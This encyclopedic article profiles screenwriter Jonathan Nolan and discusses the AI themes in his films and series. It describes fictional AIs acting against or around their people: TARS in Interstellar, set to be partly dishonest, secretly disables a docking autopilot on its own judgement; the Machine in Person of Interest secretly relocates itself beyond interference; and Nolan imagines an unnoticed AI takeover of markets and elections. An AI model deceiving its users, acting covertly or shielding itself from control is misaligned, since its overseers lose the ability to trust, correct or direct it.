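# Jonathan Nolan: screenwriter and producer of Person of Interest, Westworld and Fallout

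## From Georgetown and "Memento Mori" to the films with Christopher Nolan

Jonathan Nolan (born 6 June 1976 in London) is a British and American screenwriter, producer and director. In film, he is known mostly for his work with his older brother, the director Christopher Nolan. *Memento* (2000) is based on his story, and he co-wrote *The Prestige* (2006), *The Dark Knight* (2008), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) and *Interstellar* (2014). In television, he created the crime series *Person of Interest* and, with his wife, Lisa Joy, the science-fiction western *Westworld*. He is also an executive producer and director of *Fallout*. Much of this work features surveillance systems and thinking machines.

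Nolan is the youngest of three sons of a British father and an American mother, and he grew up in London and Chicago, where he learned to hide an unpopular English accent. He entered Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington in 1994, hoping to become a spy, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Memento writer visits campus* (2002). Hoyapedia's *Jonathan Nolan*, a biography from the university's library, records that he struggled in his first semesters. He took time off after two years, returned in 1997, switched to English and graduated in 1999. He also wrote for the student newspaper, *The Hoya*. The teacher who mattered most to him was John Glavin, and Nolan has said he is prouder of the A he got in Glavin's screenwriting class than of anything he has earned since. The killer in *Memento*, known only as "John G.", is named after Glavin.

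Some of Jonathan Nolan's credits are easy to misread. In film, a story credit goes to whoever supplied the underlying story, and a screenplay credit goes to whoever wrote the script. "Written by" covers both. Under the rules of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, an ampersand between two names means that the pair wrote as a team, while the word "and" means that they worked separately, often on successive drafts. In television, an executive producer holds a senior producing credit but may not run the series. The writer-producer in overall charge is called the showrunner, a title that seldom appears on screen.

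### "Memento Mori" and *Memento*

During his time away from Georgetown, Nolan worked as a cowboy on his relatives' farm in New Zealand and finally read *Moby-Dick*, which started him thinking about revenge. Later he travelled by motorcycle and slept in anonymous motel rooms, and he told Georgetown students in 2002 that "Memento Mori" came out of that isolation. A psychology class had already given him the story's medical premise, anterograde amnesia, which is the inability to form lasting new memories after an injury. In Filmmaker's *Past Imperfect* (2001), an interview with him and his brother, he said he had also been thinking about victims, and about how people who begin to recover sometimes force themselves to remember what happened to them. He wanted a character who could not get past that moment. He recalled at the 2024 Sundance Film Festival that he wrote the first version on an airsickness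 bag when he was 20, in a conversation that Ornelas reported in *Science vs. Fiction* (2024).

Jonathan told Christopher the idea on a drive from Chicago to Los Angeles. Christopher dates the trip to July 1997 in *Remembering Where it All Began*, an interview with Neff and Argent; other accounts put it a year earlier. Jonathan was driving, and remembers his brother going very quiet. Christopher asked to write a screenplay while Jonathan continued the story, which was coming slowly, and Jonathan agreed. Jonathan later sent him a short early draft, and Christopher built the script from that.

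Both brothers wanted to put the audience inside the head of a man who cannot remember. Jonathan's idea was to write the story as a deck of cards, shuffled before each reading so that no two readers had the same experience. Christopher eventually decided to tell it backwards. Shuffling would make the order of events arbitrary, whereas reversing it shows viewers each scene before the events that led to it, so they lack exactly the information that the hero lacks. Jonathan kept part of the card-deck idea in the film's website, which he designed around documents and clues that visitors could read in any order.

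In the published story, a man has killed Earl's wife and left Earl with a head injury, and his memory now lasts about ten minutes. The story opens with him waking in a white hospital room where notes are stuck on everything, even the toothpaste. He reads them, begins to understand, forgets, and starts again. In *Literature and Film Adaptation Theory* (2013), Ştirbeţiu counts eleven parts, which alternate between third-person narration and letters from Earl to himself. Their order is neither shuffled nor reversed. The narrated parts mostly describe Earl's routine, while the letters drive him to leave the institution.

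According to the letters, time persuades most victims to forgive, but "cowardice and forgiveness look identical at a certain distance". Earl is exempt because time no longer passes for him and he can summon his anger fresh whenever he likes. But he cannot carry out a plan that takes longer than ten minutes, so in a lucid moment he must write a list, "drafted by the guy who can see the light", with steps simple enough for all the later, bewildered Earls to follow. Friends of Words' *Memento Mori by Jonathan Nolan* (2020), a review that quotes these passages at length, also highlights a bell on which Earl has inscribed the dates of his birth and the attack, as if for a headstone.

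The list works. Earl gets out, gets tattoos, including a portrait of the attacker across his chest, and kills the man. Readers never see the killing. Gillard's *Memento*, an essay on the two works, attributes this to the point of view, because the narration stays close to Earl and he has already forgotten by the time a car is taking him away. In those last moments he is satisfied, then frantic for a pen to write down what he has done, but the driver does not give him one. In the summary of the ending in Writing Atlas' *Momento Mori*, the car hits a pothole and Earl no longer knows where he is.

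*Memento* keeps the amnesia, the murdered wife, the notes and the tattoos, but changes nearly everything else. Leonard Shelby (Guy Pearce), a former insurance investigator, lives in motels, among people who use him. Twenty-two black-and-white scenes in chronological order alternate with twenty-two colour scenes in reverse order. The two strands meet near the end, when the picture changes to colour as a Polaroid photograph develops. Teddy (Joe Pantoliano), a corrupt policeman, then tells Leonard that he killed his wife's attacker long ago and has been hunting substitutes since. Knowing he will forget this, Leonard burns the evidence, writes himself a note not to believe Teddy, and makes Teddy's licence plate his next clue.

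The film owes more to the short story than Ştirbeţiu suggests in treating it as a mere point of departure, from which the director kept the premise and part of the title. Both plots depend on instructions that a man leaves for his future self, who has no choice but to trust them. The instructions are sound in the story, which is sad because the avenger cannot remember his revenge, but in the film they are a deliberate lie. Christopher told Neff and Argent that neither his brother's story nor some of his own earlier drafts explored who killed the wife in much depth, and that he added more on it after talking to the producers and the cast. But Jonathan had his own interest in false memory. He told Filmmaker that he wanted to explore vivid memories that may be fictions pieced together from things one has heard, and he traced this partly to growing up with an older brother who told him stories.

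### An original screenplay from a short story

In February 2002 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences nominated both brothers for Best Original Screenplay for *Memento*. The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper, asked why a film that came from a short story was in that category. The Academy has one award for a screenplay "written directly for the screen" and another for a screenplay based on material "previously produced or published". Christopher's screenplay counted as original because his brother's story had not been published when he adapted it. *Memento* premiered at the Venice festival in September 2000, and *Esquire* printed "Memento Mori" in its issue of March 2001, the month in which the film opened in American cinemas.

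Georgetown's student press got the credits wrong that same month. Regan-Sachs, in *Nolan Nominated For 'Memento'* (2002), a report for *The Hoya*, called the film Jonathan's "debut screenplay", and *The Georgetown Voice* credited him with both writing and directing it. Jonathan neither wrote the screenplay nor directed the film. The entry in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Experience over nine decades of the Oscars from 1927 to 2026* reads "Screenplay by Christopher Nolan; Story by Jonathan Nolan". Jonathan worked on the shoot as a production assistant. He received his first screenplay credit for *The Prestige*, six years after *Memento*.

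Jonathan, then 25, learned of the Oscar nomination for *Memento* when a friend phoned him at 5:45 a.m. "I was kind of hoping to struggle longer," he told Regan-Sachs. The Oscar went to Julian Fellowes for *Gosford Park*. UPI (2002) reported that *Memento* was ineligible for the Writers Guild's award because its writers were not members when they made the film and the production had not signed the guild's agreement. Christopher won the screenwriting award at Sundance and the Independent Spirit Award for best screenplay.

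It remains his only Oscar nomination. The later scripts did better with the guild and with science-fiction organisations:

| Film | Jonathan Nolan's credit | Main recognition for the script |
|---|---|---|
| *Memento* (2000) | Story | Oscar nomination, Best Original Screenplay |
| *The Prestige* (2006) | Screenplay, with Christopher Nolan | Hugo Award nomination (for the film as a whole) |
| *The Dark Knight* (2008) | Screenplay, with Christopher Nolan | Writers Guild nomination, adapted screenplay; Saturn Award for writing |
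| *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) | Screenplay, with Christopher Nolan | No Oscar or Writers Guild nomination |
| *Interstellar* (2014) | Writer, with Christopher Nolan | Saturn Award for writing; Hugo nomination (for the film as a whole) |

He also did uncredited writing on *Batman Begins* (2005) and *Terminator Salvation* (2009).

### First drafts: *The Prestige*

All four co-written films credit "Jonathan Nolan and Christopher Nolan", with Jonathan's name first and the word "and", which signals separate work. This fits the routine he described at Sundance, in which he usually writes the first draft and his brother "then makes a bunch of ill-advised changes and then changes them back". He was joking about the changes, but working in this order let one brother write while the other filmed. Jonathan, for example, worked on *The Dark Knight* while Christopher was shooting *The Prestige*.

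Jonathan was already adapting *The Prestige*, Christopher Priest's novel about two rival stage magicians in the late nineteenth century, when he spoke at Georgetown in February 2002, but the film did not open until October 2006. As in "Memento Mori", much of the plot depends on what men write down. Each magician reads the other's diary, which turns out to have been planted to mislead him. One of the rivals, Robert Angier, pays the inventor Nikola Tesla to build him a machine for a teleportation trick. The machine copies him instead, and he drowns one of the two Angiers at every performance. During preparation for the film, Nolan became obsessed with the real Tesla and spent a few months in Colorado Springs, where Tesla once had a laboratory, looking for leftover equipment. Thieves and collectors had taken all of it. He thought this was perfect for the story, and at Sundance he cited Tesla's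 career as evidence that technology advances "in fits and starts".

### Batman's surveillance machine

When Jonathan was 14, Christopher gave him a Batman comic, and Batman was the only superhero who interested him as a child. He told the Sundance audience that Batman's appeal was that of a technologist, a man with no powers except the ones he builds or, as he also put it, "money and rage". In *The Dark Knight*, from a story by Christopher Nolan and David S. Goyer, the brothers deal most directly with what such a man might build.

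Early in *The Dark Knight*, Lucius Fox (Morgan Freeman), who runs Bruce Wayne's company and designs Batman's equipment, demonstrates a mobile phone that maps a building using sonar, by emitting a high-frequency pulse and recording the echoes. Later, after the Joker has blown up a hospital, Fox walks into a darkened room and finds a wall of screens. Batman has secretly given every phone in Gotham the same sonar function. Together the phones can form an image of the whole city. They also work as microphones, so the system can locate the Joker if he speaks near one.

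Fox tells Batman that this is wrong and too much power for one person. Batman replies that he has set up the machine so that only Fox can use it. Fox agrees to help once, but says he will resign if the machine stays at the company. Batman uses it to find the Joker and to prevent a massacre. Its images show him that the armed clowns in the police snipers' sights are hostages with guns taped to their hands, and that the apparent hostages are the Joker's men. When it is over, Fox types in his name, as Batman told him to, and the machine destroys itself.

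The film opened in the United States on 18 July 2008, eight days after President George W. Bush signed a law that shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their part in warrantless wiretapping. A viewer could take the scene as a defence of emergency powers or as a warning about them. The machine saves lives, which supports the first reading, but the only check on it is the conscience of two men, and thirty million people never learn that their phones were used for surveillance. The editing makes the scene harder to interpret by placing the one act of restraint, Fox walking away from the burning screens, between two well-meant deceptions, in which Batman takes the blame for another man's murders and his butler burns a letter to spare his feelings. Jonathan Nolan went on to base *Person of Interest*, a series about a surveillance AI, on the idea of such a machine.

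*The Dark Knight Rises* returns to inventions that their owner regrets. Wayne has shut down a fusion reactor because someone could turn it into a bomb, and the villain Bane does so. The thief Selina Kyle wants a program that does the opposite of the phone network by erasing a person's record from every database in the world. Wayne has kept it off the market but eventually gives it to her.

### The robots of *Interstellar*

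*Interstellar* began as a project by the producer Lynda Obst and the physicist Kip Thorne. Paramount hired Jonathan to write it in 2007, when Steven Spielberg was to direct. Christopher took over several years later and rewrote the script with his own ideas, so the shared credit does not show which brother wrote a given scene. In the finished film, crops are failing worldwide, and a former pilot, Cooper (Matthew McConaughey), leads a crew through a wormhole to look for another habitable planet.

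Two former military robots, TARS and CASE, go with them. Any talking computer on a spaceship invites comparison with HAL 9000, the soft-voiced machine in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which kills most of its crew and refuses to let the last astronaut back aboard. The script plays on the comparison from the start. TARS, a walking metal slab voiced by Bill Irwin, offers to switch on a light whenever it is joking, and adds that Cooper can use the light to find his way back after TARS blows him out of the airlock.

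Cooper can ask TARS for its settings, whereas HAL's crew cannot see what HAL is hiding. TARS's humour level is adjustable, a feature meant to help it fit in with its old unit. Its honesty is set at 90 per cent because, it explains, complete honesty is not always the safest way to deal with emotional beings. This answer is less comforting than it first sounds, because TARS is openly admitting that it is allowed to deceive.

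The murderous member of the expedition is a human, Dr Mann (Matt Damon), a celebrated astronaut waiting on one of the planets. He has faked his data so that someone will come to rescue him, and has dismantled his own robot, which he then rigs with explosives. After trying to kill Cooper, he flies off to seize the main ship, but he cannot dock safely because TARS has disabled the docking autopilot without telling Cooper. When Cooper asks what its trust setting is, TARS answers that it is apparently lower than his. HAL becomes a monster in *2001* when it shuts a man out of his ship, but TARS rescues the mission by doing much the same thing, in secret and on its own judgement. TARS differs from HAL in acting for the crew, not in being more obedient, and the audience, like Cooper, has to take its good intentions on trust.

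Near the end, Cooper sends TARS into a black hole to collect data that could save the people on Earth. His crewmate Brand (Anne Hathaway) protests that he cannot ask TARS to do this. Cooper answers that he does not have to ask, because TARS is a robot, and then follows it into the black hole. Both survive. Back among people, Cooper repairs TARS and chooses its settings again, turning the humour down when it pretends to start a self-destruct countdown.

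## Person of Interest: a crime series about a surveillance AI

Nolan finished *The Dark Knight* with two ideas that didn't fit in the film. He had realised that Batman's phone-surveillance system would need neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, to make sense of what it collected. He had also noticed that Batman on screen fights ever grander villains and seldom deals with the small crimes that fill the comics. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), which is based on an interview with him, he used both ideas in *Person of Interest* and split Bruce Wayne into two characters, a reclusive billionaire and a damaged vigilante.

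In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview*, Nolan traced part of the idea to his childhood, when security cameras went up across Britain because of the IRA's bombings. As a small boy he understood that there were more cameras than people to watch them, and he wondered about the stories they were recording that nobody saw. Anyone who did watch, he said, was looking for terrorists, not kidnappers. He mentioned the idea to J.J. Abrams, the producer of *Lost*, several hours into a meeting about possible films.

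Nolan had never worked in television before *Person of Interest*. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Dark Knight's' Jonathan Nolan takes his tales to TV* (2011), he said he liked seeing results quickly, whereas a film might take six or seven years, and that there was something tragic about learning a character's voice and then having to throw the character away. He also wanted company after a decade of writing alone. Greg Plageman, who had worked on the police dramas *NYPD Blue* and *Cold Case*, joined him once there was a pilot script. Both were executive producers, and TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* (2016) calls them co-showrunners. Nolan's company, Kilter Films, made the series with Abrams's Bad Robot and Warner Bros. Television.

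The American network CBS ordered *Person of Interest* in May 2011. The network said no drama pilot had done so well with test audiences in 15 years, and it moved the hit series *CSI* from its long-held Thursday slot to make room. The show ran for 103 episodes, from 22 September 2011 to 21 June 2016.

| Season | Broadcast | Episodes | Average US viewers per episode | Rank among US shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
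| 1 | September 2011 – May 2012 | 23 | 13.3 million | 13 |
| 2 | September 2012 – May 2013 | 22 | 14.4 million | 5 |
| 3 | September 2013 – May 2014 | 23 | 11.8 million | 8 |
| 4 | September 2014 – May 2015 | 22 | 9.4 million | 21 |
| 5 | May – June 2016 | 13 | 6.1 million | not available |

The audience shrank after CBS moved the show to a later slot on Tuesdays for the third season. CBS ended the show mainly because Warner Bros. owned it and took much of the advertising revenue, which left the network too little profit.

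Nolan has a writing credit on nine of the 103 episodes. He wrote the pilot alone, co-wrote seven more, including the finale, and shared a story credit on another. He directed one episode, "Relevance" (2013). None of the nine is in the fourth season, when the show's war between two AIs is at its height, so the show's lines about AI can't all be attributed to him. But he planned the larger story with Plageman, and he told World Screen that the writers knew at the start of each season where it would end.

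### Why the Machine gives out only a number

In the story, the US government wants a system that can foresee terrorist attacks after 11 September 2001, and Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a billionaire programmer, builds one called the Machine. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the government, supplies the Machine with phone calls, emails and camera footage, which it searches for signs that somebody is about to kill. The Machine lists threats to national security as "relevant", for government agents to deal with, and ordinary murders as "irrelevant", which the government ignores.

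Finch cannot accept that, and he has left himself a back door. The Machine uses it to send him only a Social Security number, the nine-digit number that identifies an American for tax and benefits. The number belongs to someone who will soon be involved in a violent crime, as either the victim or the killer. Finch hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer who is presumed dead, to follow the person and find out which.

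Viewers asked why such a clever system reveals so little. In *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, an October 2013 interview with Smithsonian magazine, Nolan admitted that this makes for good drama, but he also had a political reason. He wanted to know how anyone could stop officials from using a government-built system against their rivals. The simplest solution he could find was a black box, which takes in everything and lets out only the answer. He compared it to Gmail, whose users accept that a machine reads their messages to choose advertisements because Google promises that no person will read them. This safeguard also prevents anyone from checking the Machine's reasons, and the series keeps returning to the problem that Finch and Reese have to act on a tip they cannot question.

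Early in development, someone asked whether the show needed to explain where the numbers came from, or to mention a machine at all. Plageman insisted that the audience had to understand that the show was about AI. Nolan told this story in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show* (May 2014). The article attributes the question to network executives, but Nolan said only that "someone" asked. In TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* (June 2016), he said that the producers had told CBS from the beginning that the show was about AI, and that the network had been very supportive. In public, though, Nolan and Plageman at first avoided describing the Machine as a character, or as much more than a futuristic version of existing surveillance tools, according to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*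 (January 2014).

### From weekly cases to Samaritan

*Person of Interest* began as a procedural, with most episodes covering one self-contained case. Nolan defended the form because many viewers cannot watch every week, and his model was *The X-Files*, which combined weekly cases with a long-running plot. But the novelist Peter Watts, in a blog post also called *Person of Interest*, recalled giving up on the show after a month because the Machine had become "a fortune-cookie dispenser" that gave the heroes their weekly clue.

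Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television*, published after the finale in 2016, dates the change to the end of the first season. A hacker called Root (Amy Acker), who worships the Machine, kidnaps Finch to get to it. The Machine then contacts Reese through a pay phone, in a voice assembled from scraps of recordings, and begins to direct events. In the second season, the heroes learn that it has secretly arranged its own move to an unknown location, where nobody can interfere with it. Root eventually becomes its spokeswoman and their ally.

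Nolan did not want the Machine to seem like a person in a box. He compared it to the CIA in 1959, when one group was trying to assassinate Fidel Castro while another, down the hallway, was trying to befriend him. The Machine can likewise have a different relationship with each person and be sincere in all of them.

The rival AI, Samaritan, comes from an NSA project that Congress shut down because Finch finished the Machine first. A private intelligence company, Decima Technologies, gets hold of it and switches it on in the third season. Both AIs can watch the same cameras and read the same messages, but they use the information differently. Finch has taught the Machine that murder is wrong, and it gives out people's names only to save lives. Samaritan pursues order by rigging elections, hiring assassins and removing people it considers disruptive before they have done anything. It also lacks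 the Machine's black box, so its operators can point it at any target.

Decima's head, John Greer, is a former British spy who wants Samaritan to govern because, in Nolan's summary, "humans make terrible rulers". Nolan objected to calling Greer a fascist because the character had grown up during the Blitz and spent his life fighting fascism. He also promised in 2014 that the contest would be far more complicated than a good AI against an evil one. The series only partly kept this promise. The two AIs debate, through human spokespeople, whether humanity is better off with free will or firm guidance. But Samaritan treats its people as pawns while the Machine grows fond of its own, so few viewers can have been unsure for long which side to take.

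In the fourth season, the heroes are in hiding, still working on the weekly numbers while Samaritan hunts them. Much of the season's best-known episode, "If-Then-Else" (2015), written by Denise Thé, consists of the Machine's simulations of ways for the trapped team to escape. Flashbacks show Finch teaching the Machine chess and warning it that people are not pieces. In the fifth season, Finch releases a computer virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine, and Reese dies making sure that it works. Later, the Machine restores itself from a copy on a satellite, and a pay phone rings in New York.

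The AI plot caused some friction with CBS. Nolan recalled that the network could accept one invisible, all-knowing character but was less happy with two, and Plageman said that Samaritan stayed a season longer than the network wanted. Critics preferred the later seasons. On Rotten Tomatoes, the first season has 63 per cent approval and every later season has 100 per cent, although the later seasons have only eight to 14 reviews each, compared with 38 for the first. Gizmodo eventually called the series one of the best science-fiction series ever broadcast. It received little recognition at the main television awards, and its one Emmy nomination was for the pilot's sound mixing.

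AI researcher Steve Omohundro described in *Person of Interest DVD* (2014) how he recorded a discussion of AI's future with Nolan and Plageman for the third season's release. Omohundro is known for arguing that almost any goal-seeking machine will try to protect itself, as both AIs do in the series.

### What the Snowden documents confirmed

In June 2013, between the second and third seasons, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. They described PRISM, a programme that collected users' data from American internet companies. *Person of Interest*, which had opened every week with the words "You are being watched", quickly gained a reputation for having predicted this kind of surveillance. The New Republic's *NSA Surveillance on TV* listed it among shows that had seemed to predict PRISM.

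Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that his first reaction was "a mixture of jubilation and horror", but that none of it was a revelation to people who had been reading the newspapers carefully. The record supports him. He had based much of the Machine on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme led by Admiral John Poindexter and meant to find terrorists by searching huge quantities of personal data. Congress ended its funding in 2003, eight years before the pilot (Plageman told World Screen it closed in 2005). William Binney, a former NSA official, had been warning about the agency's surveillance for years. The writers also turned repeatedly to the journalist Shane Harris, whose book *The Watchers* traces the history of these programmes.

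The disclosures therefore confirmed the least original part of the premise, that the government was collecting ordinary people's communications on an enormous scale. Emerson went further when he talked to Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He said in Maass's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb* that recent events had proved "there wasn't any fiction about it".

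Person of Interest departed from reality in several ways. The NSA's PRISM programme gathered data, whereas the Machine understands what it gathers well enough to foresee a murder. Nolan said in 2013 that working out a person's motives would take a machine at least as smart as a person, and that this part of the show remained science fiction. In spring 2014, Gizmodo pointed out that surveillance in the series also works extremely well, while the real NSA's did not appear to. The show's leakers are just as exaggerated. They belong to Vigilance, an organised and violent underground movement, while Snowden copied files that his job gave him access to.

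The Machine's reliability matters because some people read the series as a defence of government surveillance. Nolan called that reading ridiculous and said the show was meant to pose questions, although he granted that it entertains the idea of such a device doing good in the right hands. But a series in which the number is right every week makes a case for the system, whatever the writers intended. The producers were more perceptive about the public. Nolan had suspected that people might not care much about mass surveillance, and Plageman thought convenience had dulled their outrage, since nobody wanted to give up their phone. Plageman admitted that he had tried private browsing software and found that it slowed everything down.

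Nolan at first enjoyed the show's reputation for foresight. "We love playfully predicting the future," he said in January 2015. Ten years later he told Semafor, "I wouldn't credit us with any particular gift for prophecy," explaining that the pieces had been there for anyone who looked.

### The forecasts of 2014 and 2015

Nolan's predictions about AI were bolder than those about surveillance, and they changed quickly. In October 2013 he said that human-level AI was still "a long way off". In May 2014 he told Gizmodo that some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "some roughly human-like form of intelligence", would emerge in the next five to ten years, perhaps before the series ended. He also told BuzzFeed that year that he was "pretty confident" of seeing AGI within ten years. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, and Nolan now talked of Google's Larry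 Page and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg racing each other to build AI. According to Semafor, he consulted people in the field, including Elon Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

Whether he was right depends on what AGI means. The term usually refers to AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only translates or plays chess. But there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached that level, as IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* notes. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a measurable standard because the lack of one makes it hard to see how far AI still has to go.

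The May 2014 forecast ran out in May 2024. By then, some prominent computer scientists had argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already counted as AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, though this was far from a consensus. Around the end of that year, OpenAI's model o3 did much better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test flexible reasoning. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported that researchers disagreed about whether this was a breakthrough towards AGI.

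The claim became much more common in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Specialists consulted for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed OpenAI's description.

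Semafor wrote in 2025 that Nolan's ten-year forecast "now seems about right". This is slightly generous, because the ten years had already passed. By Brockman's and Huang's judgement, Nolan was wrong by a little over two years, which is very good for a forecast made in 2014 by a television writer. On a stricter definition, the forecast has still not come true. Some of the show's details were more accurate. Characters fight a gun battle over game consoles because they need the graphics chips, the kind of processor that now runs most AI, and Samaritan, short of electricity, organises a mass theft of generators.

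Plageman told Maass in the summer of 2014 that the closest precedent for the race to build AI was the Manhattan Project, and that AI was "the next great existential risk". He said the difference was that the competitors now included young Silicon Valley billionaires as well as governments. Nolan had mentioned the Manhattan Project in January 2014, but he was discussing the power of companies that hold vast amounts of data and the arms race that inspired the show's second AI. Another inspiration was *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film in which an American defence computer discovers that it has a Soviet counterpart.

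Nolan's second prediction was that there would be many AIs. Writers about the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, often imagine everything merging into one mind. Nolan thought this was unlikely because the history of life had produced many competing forms. Nolan, who called his own credentials "very dubious", cited the Cretaceous period, but biologists place the most famous such explosion in the Cambrian, some 400 million years earlier. He expected computer viruses and worms to grow, by accident or design, into rival intelligences that would use people against each other. Several companies now build competing AIs, so he was right that there would be more than one. But the companies built them deliberately, and the rivalry is between the businesses, whereas in the series Samaritan and the Machine fight each other for their own ends.

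In January 2015, Nolan described an AI takeover that nobody notices in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, named after the AI that wages open war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Public figures such as Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about AI at the time, and Nolan said he liked to ask, "What if it already happened?" He argued that people once saw the hand of a god in the weather but now know better, so they would be very unlikely to suspect an invisible hand behind markets and elections, and a reasonably subtle AI could control both. This is a fine premise for a thriller but hardly works as a forecast, because a takeover that leaves no trace looks the same as no takeover. The arrival of AI has been much more public. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) recounts that Brockman closed the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

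## Westworld: robots that begin to remember

The two AIs of *Person of Interest* have no bodies, and for much of the series the audience can only guess what they are thinking. J.J. Abrams suggested that Nolan try a show with "a little more of the point of view of the robots", according to Semafor. The result was *Westworld*, which ran on HBO for four seasons and 36 episodes, from 2 October 2016 to 14 August 2022. Most of it takes place in and around a Wild West theme park, where rich visitors called guests can do as they like to lifelike robots called hosts. Nolan and his wife, Lisa Joy, created the series and were its showrunners.

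They based it on a 1973 film of the same name, written and directed by the novelist Michael Crichton. In the film, the robots of a similar park break down and one of them, a gunslinger played by Yul Brynner, hunts the guests. Nolan saw it as a boy in England. He said in a 2016 radio interview, Fresh Air's *'Westworld' Creators Explore The 'Dark Thrills' Of The Digital Age*, that Brynner's character still gave him "nightly panics". He admired Crichton for imagining robots whose whole purpose is to serve people's fantasies. He also thought Crichton had foreseen open-world video games such as *Grand Theft Auto*, in which players wander freely and can attack almost anyone they meet.

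Accounts differ on who chose the film. Semafor credits Nolan and Joy, but Anchorage Daily News (2016) reported that Abrams had long been fascinated by it and hired the couple to reimagine it. The second account fits what Nolan said in an interview on the digital newsstand Magzter, that it was Abrams who saw a series in the film. The producer Jerry Weintraub had also been pushing for a remake for years.

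Joy had never seen the film. She was a lawyer before she wrote for the television series *Pushing Daisies* and *Burn Notice*, and *Westworld* was the first project she and Nolan worked on together. BroadwayWorld's *HBO Picks Up WESTWORLD Pilot from J.J. Abrams & Jonathan Nolan* (2013) reported that HBO ordered a pilot at the end of August 2013. HBO ordered a full series in November 2014. TV Guide's *HBO Orders Star-Studded Drama Westworld to Series* (2014) quotes the official description, "a dark odyssey about the dawn of artificial consciousness". HBO first planned to show the series in 2015, but it premiered a year later than planned.

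Nolan directed the pilot, the first-season finale and the third-season premiere. He wrote all three with Joy and co-wrote several other episodes, including the fourth with the comics writer Ed Brubaker. Crichton, who died in 2008, has a "based on" credit. In a 2024 lawsuit over another Warner Bros. series, *The Pitt*, his estate argued that he deserved a "created by" credit on *Westworld* too.

### Loops, reveries and a voice in the head

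Each host follows a loop, a scripted routine that restarts every day or so unless a guest interrupts it. Dolores Abernathy (Evan Rachel Wood), a rancher's daughter, wakes, greets her father and rides into town. By nightfall someone has often murdered her family. Technicians repair the hosts and wipe their memories, and her loop starts again. Nolan and Joy took the idea partly from minor characters in video games, who carry on with their chores whether or not a player is watching. Joy told Magzter's interviewer that she and Nolan would be very easy hosts to program because their loop of meals and work was so tiny.

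Nolan compared the hosts to Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, except that somebody designed their amnesia. That film's reversed scenes leave viewers as lost as Leonard. The first season of *Westworld* leaves them as lost as the hosts by mixing two periods about 30 years apart without telling the audience. William, a shy first-time guest who falls in love with Dolores, turns out to be the younger self of the Man in Black (Ed Harris), the sadist who torments her. Hosts do not age, and they relive memories as vividly as the present, so neither Dolores nor a first-time viewer can tell which period she is in.

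She can remember because of the reveries, small gestures that the park's co-founder, Robert Ford (Anthony Hopkins), adds to the hosts in a software update to make them more lifelike. Each gesture draws on a memory that the technicians thought they had erased, and the hosts begin to recover the rest. Nolan got this detail from an uncle, an engineer, who told him that the National Security Agency disposes of hard drives by overwriting them three times and then drilling holes in them, because deleted data is hard to get rid of.

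The trouble spreads from host to host. Dolores's father finds a photograph of the outside world and breaks down. He whispers a line to her from *Romeo and Juliet*, "These violent delights have violent ends", which acts as a trigger. Maeve (Thandiwe Newton), who runs the town's brothel, starts to see a daughter she had in an earlier role.

The show's explanation of consciousness combines memory with a theory from the American psychologist Julian Jaynes, who published *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* in 1976. In a theory that few scholars accept as history, Jaynes argued that people were not conscious in the modern sense until about 3,000 years ago. In his account, one half of the brain issued commands, the other half heard them as the voices of gods, and people obeyed. They came to recognise the voice as their own thinking only when this arrangement broke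 down and they acquired a language for talking about the self.

Nolan and Joy put the objection into the script. Ford explains to Bernard (Jeffrey Wright), the head of programming, that his late partner Arnold had made the hosts hear their code as an inner voice, hoping that their own voices would eventually replace it. Bernard replies that the theory has been discredited. Ford says that may be true of it as an account of human minds, but people can still use it as a plan for building an artificial one. This is a clever way to rescue the idea, because an engineer could build a machine that worked as Jaynes described even if he was completely wrong about the ancient Greeks.

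In the finale, "The Bicameral Mind", Dolores understands that the voice she has been following is her own, then shoots Ford in front of the park's investors. Ford has arranged the occasion himself, so it is hard to say how free she is. It is just as hard to say how free Maeve is, because her escape from the park follows a script that someone has given her, until she gets off the train to look for her daughter. The crew filmed the season with Steadicams, which give a smooth image, but switched to a handheld camera for some scenes in the finale in which hosts act of their own accord.

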